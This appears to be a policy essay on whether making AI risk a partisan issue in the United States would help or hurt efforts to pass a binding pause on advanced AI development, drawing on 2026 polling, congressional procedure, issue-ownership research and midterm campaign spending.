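# Whether partisan polarization of AI risk would help or hurt demands for a pause

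## What the dispute is about and how US law gets made

An AI pause is a binding national or international halt or limit on developing AI systems more capable than a set level. Most people who want one fear that such systems could escape human control. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. AI laboratories did not stop, and campaigners have since looked more to governments. In the United States, they disagree about how to deal with the two parties. Some want the Democrats or the Republicans to take up the pause as their own cause. Others think this would do the pause great harm, because the rival party would then have a reason to fight it.

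The dispute starts from the fact that most Americans say AI is moving too fast, yet as 2026 ends Congress has passed no pause. In late September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Other pollsters got similar answers earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported 63 percent too quickly and 2 percent too slowly in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent and 2 percent in May. The lowest figure came from a September poll of voters, in which half said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

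Differences in wording probably explain some of that spread. Sixteen percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. The January poll behind Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, and 6 in 10 called it too quick. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51 percent said in March that AI was moving faster than they had expected. That question measures surprise, and someone delighted by the pace could give the same answer.

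People also want the government to do more. In the same March survey, 74 percent said it was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 percent thought it had done too little. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) noted in October that even the leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, an Associated Press story of 15 September (PBS News 2026), described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

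### What counts as a pause

Under this definition, a pause is *binding*, so neither a company's promise to slow down nor a request like the 2023 letter counts. It covers *development*, so a ban on selling or deploying a finished system doesn't qualify either. It applies above *a set level*, which lawmakers would have to specify, perhaps by the amount of computation a developer uses in training or by scores on tests of ability. Ordinary AI products below that level could stay on the market.

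Most AI bills would require less than a pause. A testing rule lets a company build whatever it likes if it runs certain tests and, usually, reports the results. Disclosure rules, liability for damage and whistleblower protections also leave the company free to go on to a stronger system. A borderline case is a testing rule that forbids further development until a system passes. If no existing test can show that the system is safe, the rule works as a pause until one can.

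The distinction matters because the biggest majorities in the polls are for the weaker measures. In September 2026, 86 percent of the adults surveyed for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, found that 80 percent favored keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed progress. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 81 percent also said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 percent said the opposite, as International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported. A senator could cite any of these results to justify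 voting for a testing law and still oppose a pause.

Support for stopping AI development drops when polls offer other options. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four statements about what AI companies in the US should do and asked which came closest to their thinking. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and forty-seven percent chose slowing down. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?*, concluded from its own September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

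Advocates of a pause can cite a much more favorable figure from Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter, which reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such measures, which is a reason for some caution, but its figure and Quinnipiac's can both be right. Nearly three-quarters of adults in the institute's survey also supported slow, heavily regulated development. If both questions went to the same people, at least a third of them must have supported both policies. It seems that many Americans would accept a pause but would choose something milder if it were offered, so an opponent of a pause needs only to offer a milder policy.

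It may be easier to win support for a limit on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, than for a general pause. Such a limit would be close to a pause that applies only above a very high level of capability. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published just before the midterm elections, describes a survey in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence. But voters who disapprove of companies building it do not necessarily want Congress to forbid it, and Fox News found that 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

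None of these percentages measures salience, which is how much an issue affects people's votes. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then choose a candidate based on grocery prices, so a legislator can ignore that person's view on AI without losing their vote. Low salience alone would be enough to explain the puzzle, and it is one reason a majority of 64 percent can lose to a much smaller group that cares more.

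### The votes a pause would need

Another part of the explanation is that a bill can fail at several points. A federal statute has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form and then go to the president. The House can pass a bill by a simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. The Senate can also pass a bill by a simple majority, but only after debate ends, and for most bills ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. Blocking a bill by refusing to end debate is called a filibuster. The 60 votes are three-fifths of all sitting senators, not just those present, so an absent senator helps a filibuster as much as one who votes no.

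The filibuster is a Senate practice that the Constitution does not mention. A simple majority of senators could abolish it by setting a new precedent, as majorities did for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. So far no majority has wanted to do this for ordinary bills, partly because its members expect to be in the minority again.

The main way around the filibuster is reconciliation, a budget procedure that caps Senate debate at 20 hours, after which tax and spending measures can pass by simple majority, or with 50 votes and the vice president's tie-breaker. A plain ban on training powerful models would probably not qualify, since it is neither a tax nor spending, but a tax on such training might.

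The president can then sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance.

Treaties follow a different process. The president's negotiators agree on a text with other countries, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, and the president then ratifies it. The House doesn't vote on treaties, but many have little domestic effect until both chambers pass a law to carry them out. Presidents can also submit an international agreement to both chambers as an ordinary bill, which lowers the Senate requirement from 67 votes to 60.

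The president can issue an executive order to direct federal agencies without a vote in Congress, but only within powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives. Joe Biden used one in October 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

| Instrument | What it takes | Who can undo it |
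|---|---|---|
| Statute | House majority; 60 senators to end debate, then a Senate majority; the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | A later Congress by the same route; courts, if it breaches the Constitution |
| Budget measure (reconciliation) | House majority; Senate majority; the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto; taxes, spending and debt only | A later Congress, by simple majorities if the repeal is also a budget measure |
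| Executive order | The president's signature, within existing legal powers | The same president or any later one, by signature; Congress by statute; courts |
| Treaty | The president's agreement with other countries; two-thirds of senators present | In practice the president alone, by withdrawing, though the law on this is unsettled; Congress can override its effect inside the country by statute |

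A bill also has to be scheduled for a vote. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader, both chosen by the majority party in their chamber, largely decide which bills reach the floor. A bill with enough votes to pass can sit in committee for years because the leaders don't want to hold a vote. In the House, 218 members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but majority members who sign are defying their own leaders, and few such petitions succeed.

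Together, these rules make it easier for a party to block a measure than to pass one. A party that holds the presidency, the House and the Senate, known as unified government, can pass a budget measure alone. It can pass an ordinary statute alone only if it also has 60 senators, which last happened for a few months in 2009 and 2010, or if it ends the filibuster. No party has held two-thirds of both chambers since the Congress of 1965 and 1966.

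Passing a pause with one party's votes will be even harder for the next two years. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, but Trump's term runs until January 2029. A pause bill that only Democrats supported would fail in the Senate because it would lack 60 votes. If it somehow passed, it would need either Trump's signature or dozens of Republican votes to override a veto. So relying on one party is mostly a bet on 2029 or later, unless the president changes course, and a pause before then would need Republican support.

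### Polarization, sorting and plain disagreement

Whether those Republican votes would be there depends on whether the issue becomes polarized once a party takes it up. Polarization means the parties moving apart on an issue, among leaders, among voters, or both. People can disagree angrily about a policy without the issue being polarized. Suppose 25 Democratic and 25 Republican senators favored a pause and the other 50 opposed it. The Senate would be evenly split, but the issue would not be polarized, because knowing a senator's party would not help predict the vote. If nearly all 50 supporters were Democrats instead, the count would be the same, but finding ten more would be much harder.

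Polarization among leaders shows up in speeches, party platforms and roll-call votes, and it can happen within months. Voters usually polarize by sorting, which means they change their view on an issue to match their party, or change their party to match their view. Sorting doesn't require anyone to become more extreme, and national polls can miss it altogether. Suppose 100 voters are split evenly between the two parties, and 32 in each party say AI is moving too fast, for a total of 64 percent. If 14 Democrats then adopt that opinion and 14 Republicans drop it, the total is still 64 percent, but it now consists of 46 Democrats and 18 Republicans. A Republican legislator who backed a pause would then be going against most of the party's own voters.

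That kind of sorting had not happened by September 2026, when majorities of both parties' supporters told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Leaders can still split on an issue while their voters agree about it. The campaigners disagree about whether voters would then follow their leaders, and how much it would matter if they did.

### Three positions

Some campaigners want one major party to adopt the pause as its own cause, even if the other does not. They think the party's money, votes and control of the agenda would be worth the other side's hostility, and that a cause without a party tends to be put off indefinitely.

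Others want to keep AI risk out of party conflict by working with legislators of both parties and avoiding language and endorsements that mark a cause as left or right. They expect a pause identified with one party to lose the votes it needs from the other, and any law passed without those votes to be an early target for repeal.

A third group wants a transpartisan coalition, in which factions of the left and right back the same measure for different reasons. Union members might back it because they worry about jobs, for example, and religious conservatives because they worry about human dignity. The group is happy to have a loud political fight as long as it is against the AI companies and their allies in both parties.

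## The case for giving the pause a party home

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but neither party has committed much to that position. A senator can agree with it in an interview and then do nothing, and party leaders face no political penalty for letting a pause bill sit in committee. People who want one party to adopt the pause think ideas with mild support in both parties usually stall this way, because hardly anyone works to pass them even when hardly anyone objects.

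A party could give a pause practical help that majority support in polls can't. When a party controls a chamber, its leaders tend to schedule votes on what they promised in the campaign. Its committee chairs can hold hearings and hire staff who learn the subject and keep drafting bills after the press loses interest. Its donors help elect people who back the measure, and its whips press wavering members to vote for it. Some of this support continues when the party is out of power, through governors, state legislatures and sympathetic foundations, as it has for both sides of the abortion dispute. The other party's hostility is a real drawback, but on this view a pause is closer to becoming law if half of Congress is committed to it than if all of Congress vaguely likes it.

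Most people who make this case in public have the Democrats in mind. Shaunna Thomas directs Guardrails Alliance, an AI safety group that tech workers help fund. In Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026), she argued that Republican leaders and the Trump administration are at odds with most Americans on AI, which is "a very important place for Democrats to be stepping into — boldly." A year earlier, The New Republic's *Americans Hate AI. Will the Democrats Join Them?* had called AI "the perfect wedge issue to ride back to power". Bunch (2025) titled a newsletter *In 2026, America needs an anti-AI party*. A Politico report that Low (2025) reposted described a growing argument among Democrats for being "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI". Schneier on Security's March essay, *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026), was unusual in seeing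 an opening for candidates of either party.

Little of this is about a pause, though. The New Republic gave three reasons for Democrats to turn on the industry: a financial bubble that could end in a bailout, job losses, and the harm that chatbots and junk content do in daily life. The danger that AI escapes human control is not among them. A Democratic Party that followed this advice might restrict data centers, make companies pay for layoffs and never vote on a pause. An advocate of a pause could answer that a party already fighting the AI companies would be easier to persuade than one that takes their money. That seems plausible, but it is an additional claim that the people quoted here haven't made.

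### What it means to own an issue

Political scientists would call the goal *issue ownership*, a lasting public belief that one party handles an issue better or cares about it more. The standard account is Petrocik's *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996). In this account, a party's core supporters care about a problem more than other people do, so politicians who depend on them spend years proposing laws and funding to address it. The wider public comes to see that party as the one that is serious about the problem. At election time, candidates try to focus voters on the problems their own party has a better reputation for handling.

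Changing which issue voters have in mind can change an election result without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose voters thinking mainly about health care prefer candidate A by 60 to 40, and voters thinking mainly about crime prefer candidate B by the same margin. If 70 of 100 voters are thinking about health care and the other 30 about crime, A wins with 54 votes. If those numbers are reversed, A loses with 46. So A's campaign does better by talking about health care than by arguing about crime.

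Petrocik tested the theory on presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports to see what the candidates stressed and surveys to see which problems voters named as important. The candidates stressed different problems, and the problems voters named helped predict their votes even after he accounted for party loyalty and other standard influences.

Some issues have no permanent owner. *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* (Petrocik et al., 2003) puts the economy, the conduct of officials and the country's standing abroad in this group. Which party benefits from these issues depends on events, because a candidate can claim credit for good times or blame the other side for bad ones. AI risk might work the same way. If a serious AI accident happened before January 2029, Democrats could blame a Republican president for it whether or not they had spent years on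 the subject. Ownership can also change hands. Green and Jennings use decades of opinion data from five countries to show how parties gain and lose it.

In work on Belgian voters, Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues distinguished two senses in which a party can "own" an issue. Voters may believe the party would deal with the issue best (competence), or it may just be the party they think of when someone mentions the issue (association). For example, a voter may associate the environment with a Green party but trust a larger party to run environmental policy. A party could become associated with AI risk through a few years of speeches and bills. That might be enough to get the pause onto its agenda, but the association would win the party few extra votes unless people also believed it could handle the problem.

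Patrick Egan's *Partisan Priorities* (2013) is probably the best academic support for giving the pause a party home, though it also contains a warning. Egan found that when a party is in power, the issues it owns get more federal money and more legislation. He did not find that conditions on those issues improved more when that party governed, or that its policies on them were more popular. If anything, lawmakers paid less attention to public opinion on the issues their party owned, because they were answering to activists.

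This is partly good news for the pause. In the Quinnipiac poll, more Americans wanted to slow AI development than to stop it, so a party that followed the average voter would adopt something milder than a pause. A party that followed its activists might go further, but only if those activists worried about losing control of AI. Among Democrats, people angry about electricity bills and layoffs far outnumber those with that worry. Egan's results also give no reason to expect that a party that owned the issue would design a pause well, with a sensible threshold and an agency able to enforce it.

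### Why some movements got a lasting place

Ownership of this kind usually comes from an alliance between a party and a movement, and most movements that seek one fail. Daniel Schlozman's *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015) compares several attempts. Organized labor became what he calls an anchor of the Democratic Party starting in the 1930s, and the Christian Right became one for the Republicans starting in the late 1970s. The Populists of the 1890s and the anti-Vietnam War movement did not become anchors. The Democrats took up the Populists' demand for silver money in 1896 and lost the election, and the Populists' own party soon fell apart. The antiwar movement helped George McGovern win the Democratic nomination in 1972, but he lost 49 states, and the movement faded as the war ended.

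In Schlozman's account, party leaders accept an alliance when it offers a route to a majority that their existing partners will tolerate. Unions and churches could offer this because they had members, money and local networks that their parties lacked, and could turn people out at every election. In return, they influenced their parties' programs for decades, but some of what they wanted came late or not at all. The Supreme Court did not overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision protecting abortion, until 2022. Unions have never won repeal of the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law restricting strikes and union organizing, although Democrats have controlled both Congress and the presidency several times since.

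Supporters of a pause have expertise and some rich donors, but they lack local organizations like union halls or congregations. They also want results much sooner than the Christian Right got them. Their best hope of gaining similar influence in a party is probably to join a group that already has it. Unions already worry about what AI will do to jobs, and they know how to get a party to act. It is much less clear whether they would use their influence to limit future systems when their members are worried about layoffs now.

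### What AI money bought in 2026

The midterms gave some idea of what money can do for either side. Most of the AI money went through two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend without limit as long as they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic for its nonprofit arm.

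The Leading the Future and Public First networks both supported Democrats and Republicans. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Leading the Future had raised $125 million by November, mainly from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It gave $20 million each to an arm aimed at Democratic voters and one aimed at Republican voters. It funded an ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates did much the same, and AI got little mention in either network's ads.

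AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Curi reported $48 million for AI safety groups and individual donors. The two totals probably overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. Both figures are small for a US election. Political advertising in the midterms came to more than $11 billion, and Elon Musk alone gave over $400 million, five times what all the AI super PACs spent.

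The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million on his race. Stan's figures for the race are slightly higher, at about $15 million from Public First for Bores and more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the early attacks had helped Bores, who was nowhere near the front. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super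 PAC* (2026).

Leading the Future then became cautious, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The only close race where it spent heavily was the Senate race in South Carolina. It put $4.8 million behind the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the other side, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that backs AI and data center regulation, won all six races it spent in.

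These results are weak evidence that money for regulation wins and money against it loses, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. A Democratic group could win six out of six in such a year without persuading anyone about AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives another reason to distrust win rates. The main cryptocurrency super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, then advertised a success rate of about 92 percent.

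The money did affect how much candidates feared the industry. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates of both parties, told Curi he got involved because politicians might keep quiet if "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" was ready to go after them. A party could help most by reducing that fear. A super PAC with $100 million can easily target a single legislator who backs a pause, but punishing 200 who share that position is much harder, and the party's own committees and donors would spend to defend them.

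A party home would bring more money to both the pause and its opponents. Leading the Future funds both Democrats and Republicans because it can hope to find allies in both parties. If the Democrats adopted a pause, AI companies and their investors would have good reason to give much more, and to give nearly all of it to Republicans. $100 million is very little compared with what these companies are worth. I see no way to tell from 2026 which side would gain more.

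### Whether AI moved votes

A party is more likely to adopt a cause that wins elections, and the evidence that AI does so is weak. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people after the midterms what had driven their vote. AI came last, at 1 percent, as Mills reported from a discussion with the firm's founder, Brent Buchanan. But in another poll, which Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial factor in how they chose between candidates for Congress.

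Differences between the questions probably explain most of the gap. People who can call any number of issues "major" will say it about many of them, and larger shares said it about corruption and the cost of living than about AI. Cygnal's figure seems closer to the kind of salience that matters here, because it suggests how many people might have voted differently if AI had not been an issue, and that number was very small.

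Voters did act when given a direct vote. On 3 November, the side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 local measures. Those votes were about the buildings and their noise, water use and electricity bills, and someone can vote to keep a data center out of town without having any view on how capable AI should become.

Supporters of a party home reply that salience isn't fixed. Voters tend to care about what campaigns talk about, and a party can get hundreds of candidates talking about the same thing. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, tried a version of this by calling for a ban on superintelligence and tying AI to jobs and affordability, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired ads against tech companies or data centers, according to a count from Semafor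 quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

AI was still at 1 percent in Cygnal's poll after all those ads. This weakens the reply only slightly, because few of the ads can have been about a pause and no presidential nominee was on the ballot to make the case nationally. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers. Voters may be ready to hear about AI from Democrats even though it didn't decide their vote.

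A better argument for a party home is that a party can win an election on other issues, such as grocery prices, and then legislate on AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks this is already happening. He doubts that AI decided many votes in November, but he expects the new Democratic majorities to pass a bill early in 2027 with tough safety standards and mandatory approval of the most powerful models. Democrats passed their 2022 climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, when few voters named climate as the country's main problem. Causes that few voters prioritize have the most to gain from this route, because they could never win an election by themselves. But the route depends on the party's leaders wanting to act when voters aren't forcing them to.

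### The risk of capture

That dependence worries some people who otherwise like the idea of a party home. In *Uneasy Alliances* (1999), the political scientist Paul Frymer described what he called *electoral capture*, in which a group votes overwhelmingly for one party and the other party makes no effort to win it over. The group's own party then has little reason to deliver anything, because the group's voters can only stay home or back a third party, and either choice helps the party they like least. Frymer's main example was Black voters, first as Republicans after the Civil War and later as Democrats. He argued that leaders of both parties played down Black voters' demands because they were competing for white swing voters whom those demands might put off.

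Some Democrats already treat AI the way a party treats a captured group's issue. AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* describes how governors Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York signed AI oversight laws but derailed stronger measures under pressure from tech donors. Party strategists advised candidates in 2026 not to antagonize pro-AI interests, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Futurism (2026). The headline of Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) suggests that likely presidential candidates avoided reporters' questions about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a pause. When Guardrails Alliance opposed some Democrats this year, others in the party made the argument that captured groups hear whenever they try to use their leverage, warning that this opposition could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate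 AI.

Still, the comparison with Frymer's case is loose. Swing voters don't seem to mind slowing AI down, so Democratic leaders have less to fear from the public than from donors, and donors matter less to a party that has decided to campaign against them. More basically, far fewer voters care mainly about a pause. Democrats could not win without Black voters, but a party could lose every pause voter with little effect on its results. It might adopt the language of AI safety, pass a testing law and do nothing more.

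Groups that have avoided capture by a party have often used primaries, where they can punish a politician without helping the other party. Bores's race suggests this can work for AI. He lost, but the subject had drawn so much money and attention that the winner also campaigned on AI safety. The tactic suits safe seats like that one, where the primary decides who goes to Congress and nobody can plausibly say that opposing a Democrat will elect a Republican.

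## The case for keeping AI risk out of party conflict

Even a party that kept its promises on AI might do the pause more harm than good, because of how the other party would react. People who want to stay out of party conflict rest their case on four premises:

1. A pause needs votes from both parties.
2. If one party adopts the pause, the other will turn against it.
3. A party that turns against a cause stays against it for years.
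4. AI is advancing too fast for anyone to wait those years out.

If all four claims are true, AI risk becoming one party's issue would make a pause less likely in the time available. But avoiding that wouldn't necessarily produce a pause. Advocates would have to keep either party from claiming the issue, and then find enough votes in both.

The first premise is close to certain while Trump is in office. In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal AI rules was unlikely before early 2029, whoever won Congress. After that, a party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress might be able to pass a pause law alone, but it would be very unlikely to get a treaty approved that way. The law would also have to survive the other party's return to power, which Biden's AI order did not.

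Climate policy is the usual example of one party's support driving the other away. On AI, Trump opposed a slowdown before Democrats had agreed on any policy, so his opposition can't simply be a reaction to their position. Not all Republicans have followed him. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, said in September that "we must slow down development". Within days, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. If a pause became a Democratic cause, it could lose the support of Republicans like Rogers, because they would have to choose between backing a slowdown and siding with their party.

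Climate, guns and tobacco offer the longest records of how a party's hostility persists. On AI risk, hostility would not have to last decades to matter, since a single presidential term of it might be enough.

*The current AI strategic landscape*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a veteran of campaigns on inequality and emissions, warns that a left-right split would mean serious trouble and that there is probably no time for slow progress. But the shortage of time also counts against slow cross-party persuasion. How much it strengthens the case for avoiding polarization depends on when dangerous systems arrive. If they arrive before 2029, a pause would need the support of Trump or a great many Republicans, so driving Republicans away would be fatal to it. If they arrive in the 2030s, a party might have time to win unified government first.

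### Keeping other causes out

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good, hope to settle AI safety rules before the parties start fighting over them. They would brief both parties together, hold expert forums, and set up a confidential system for AI companies to report incidents. They would also keep some distance from campaigns against biased algorithms, which many Republicans see as left-wing. Their precedents include aviation safety and ozone protection, where experts and industry helped write the rules. This approach suits a testing or reporting law better than a pause, since airlines could follow safety rules without having to stop flying.

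*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people in AI safety often debate strategy, argues that AI safety advocates should keep quiet about unrelated political issues, such as immigration, housing and the Middle East. It compares advocates who speak out on these issues to an astronomer who finds an asteroid heading for Earth and then posts about zoning reform between television appearances. People would reasonably wonder how worried the astronomer was. The post calls politics that the mission requires, such as licensing and treaties, "load-bearing", and everything else "hobby politics". A pause is load-bearing, so advocates can fight for it as hard as they like.

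The post proposes three rules. Organizations should take no position on other subjects and endorse no candidates, except perhaps on the basis of AI safety. The more public someone's role is, the more that person should keep opinions on other subjects private. And advocates should recruit champions on both the left and the right, because saying that everyone is at risk won't be enough. Climate campaigners also had a universal message, the post argues, but hostile industries still presented the campaigners' cause as left-wing.

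The movement would give up little by following these rules, and they seem sensible even for someone who wants one party to champion a pause. But they can remove only one reason for Republicans to distrust a pause. A conservative who dislikes regulation would still dislike a binding limit on private companies, even if its supporters said little about housing.

A reader of the post objected that avoiding the left had already done damage. The reader argued that people worried about AI joined the companies building it because they didn't belong to a political movement that would have made them warier of commercial motives. The post's author replied that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, and that Republicans were in power and would matter even if they lost the midterms. Republicans did lose the midterms, but most of that reply still holds because Trump can veto bills.

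### Passing bills quietly

Some advocates would go further and delay public attention to AI while friendly legislators pass useful bills. They draw on an idea called Secret Congress, which Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon described in June 2021 in Yglesias's newsletter, Slow Boring. They pointed out that Congress passes substantial bipartisan laws that hardly anyone hears about. In Barack Obama's last two years, it rewrote federal school policy and banned plastic microbeads in beauty products. In Trump's first term, it put $35 billion into clean energy research and cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, in a measure that did not become known as a climate bill.

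Yglesias and Bazelon think these deals are possible because they get little attention. When a popular, well-known bill passes with votes from both parties, the president gets credit, so legislators in the other party have a reason to block it even if they like what is in it. Their primary voters may also punish them for helping. The president gets little credit for an obscure bill, so legislators can vote on its content. Yglesias and Bazelon cite the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that the parties in Congress move further apart on an issue when a president champions it. They advise advocates to brief congressional staff, help interested members with legislative work, and avoid presenting the bill as a win for either side.

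This is poor advice for a mass movement that wants a pause. Slow Boring warned against "building a mass membership group", which is much of what such a movement does. A pause would also be almost impossible to keep obscure, because it would stop some of the world's richest companies from building their next product, and they could publicize it widely. If they kept quiet in public, that might be worse, because lobbyists would still reach legislators who had heard nothing from voters.

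In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a mass movement would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and that those concerns would then take it over. Opponents could dismiss it as a paid imitation of public anger, and its more extreme protesters would embarrass the experts who talk to officials. Leicht also doubted that a movement could change its demands as fast as the technology changes. A campaign to pause AI at GPT-4's level, for example, would have been left with an unworkable demand.

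A pause law could partly meet that last objection by letting an agency revise the threshold. The others are harder to answer, but a pause movement that accepted them would give up its main source of pressure. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that AI safety advocates may need a broader base to get what they want. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* blames low awareness for the failure to apply safety measures experts already know about. If that is right, delaying public attention would delay the measures too.

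Congress's record since 2021 doesn't support a strict version of the Secret Congress theory. In 2021 and 2022, members of both parties voted for a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion semiconductor and research law, and the first major gun safety law in decades. Yglesias and Bazelon had counted an early version of the semiconductor bill as a quiet success, but the infrastructure and gun laws were front-page news. Solender thinks the parties now come together most often in crises.

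In September 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, privately negotiated an AI safety bill. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people close to the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. So a public alarm seems to have prompted the talks, and privacy may have helped the senators bargain.

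Cross-party support can also fail to produce a law. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger package, then died in the House, as IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* recounts. A pause that stayed out of party conflict would still need House leaders willing to hold a vote.

### How AI bills became partisan in the states

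State legislatures were passing AI laws before Congress paid much attention, and only some of those laws split the parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *Policy & Internet*, January 2026) investigates why. It uses a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022, then traces how three states passed AI regulations between 2019 and 2022.

The survey found broad agreement on general questions. Sixty-five percent of legislators said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Seventy-three percent considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. The parties disagreed more about what government should do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less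 supportive of building the government's own AI expertise.

The evidence for this agreement is weaker than it looks. The survey was emailed to 7,355 legislators and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Those who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties on a question like the one about risks would have to reach roughly 16 points to be statistically significant. The survey could easily have missed smaller disagreements. It was also conducted before ChatGPT came out, when few legislators had much reason to have a party line on AI.

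The laws themselves are better evidence, because legislators had to vote on them:

| Law | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to public inspection the tools that courts use to assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to review video interviews | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Required employers who choose interviewees by AI alone to report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans opposed |
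| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Some Republicans in favor |

From these cases, Jacobson and colleagues identified four things that can trigger a party split. One is the *definition of the problem*. Idaho's bill barely got out of committee when it required proof that the tools were free of racial bias. It passed without opposition after its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and presented the bill as a transparency measure. Another is the *policy tool*. Republicans in Illinois accepted notice and consent, but some objected when the state asked companies for data.

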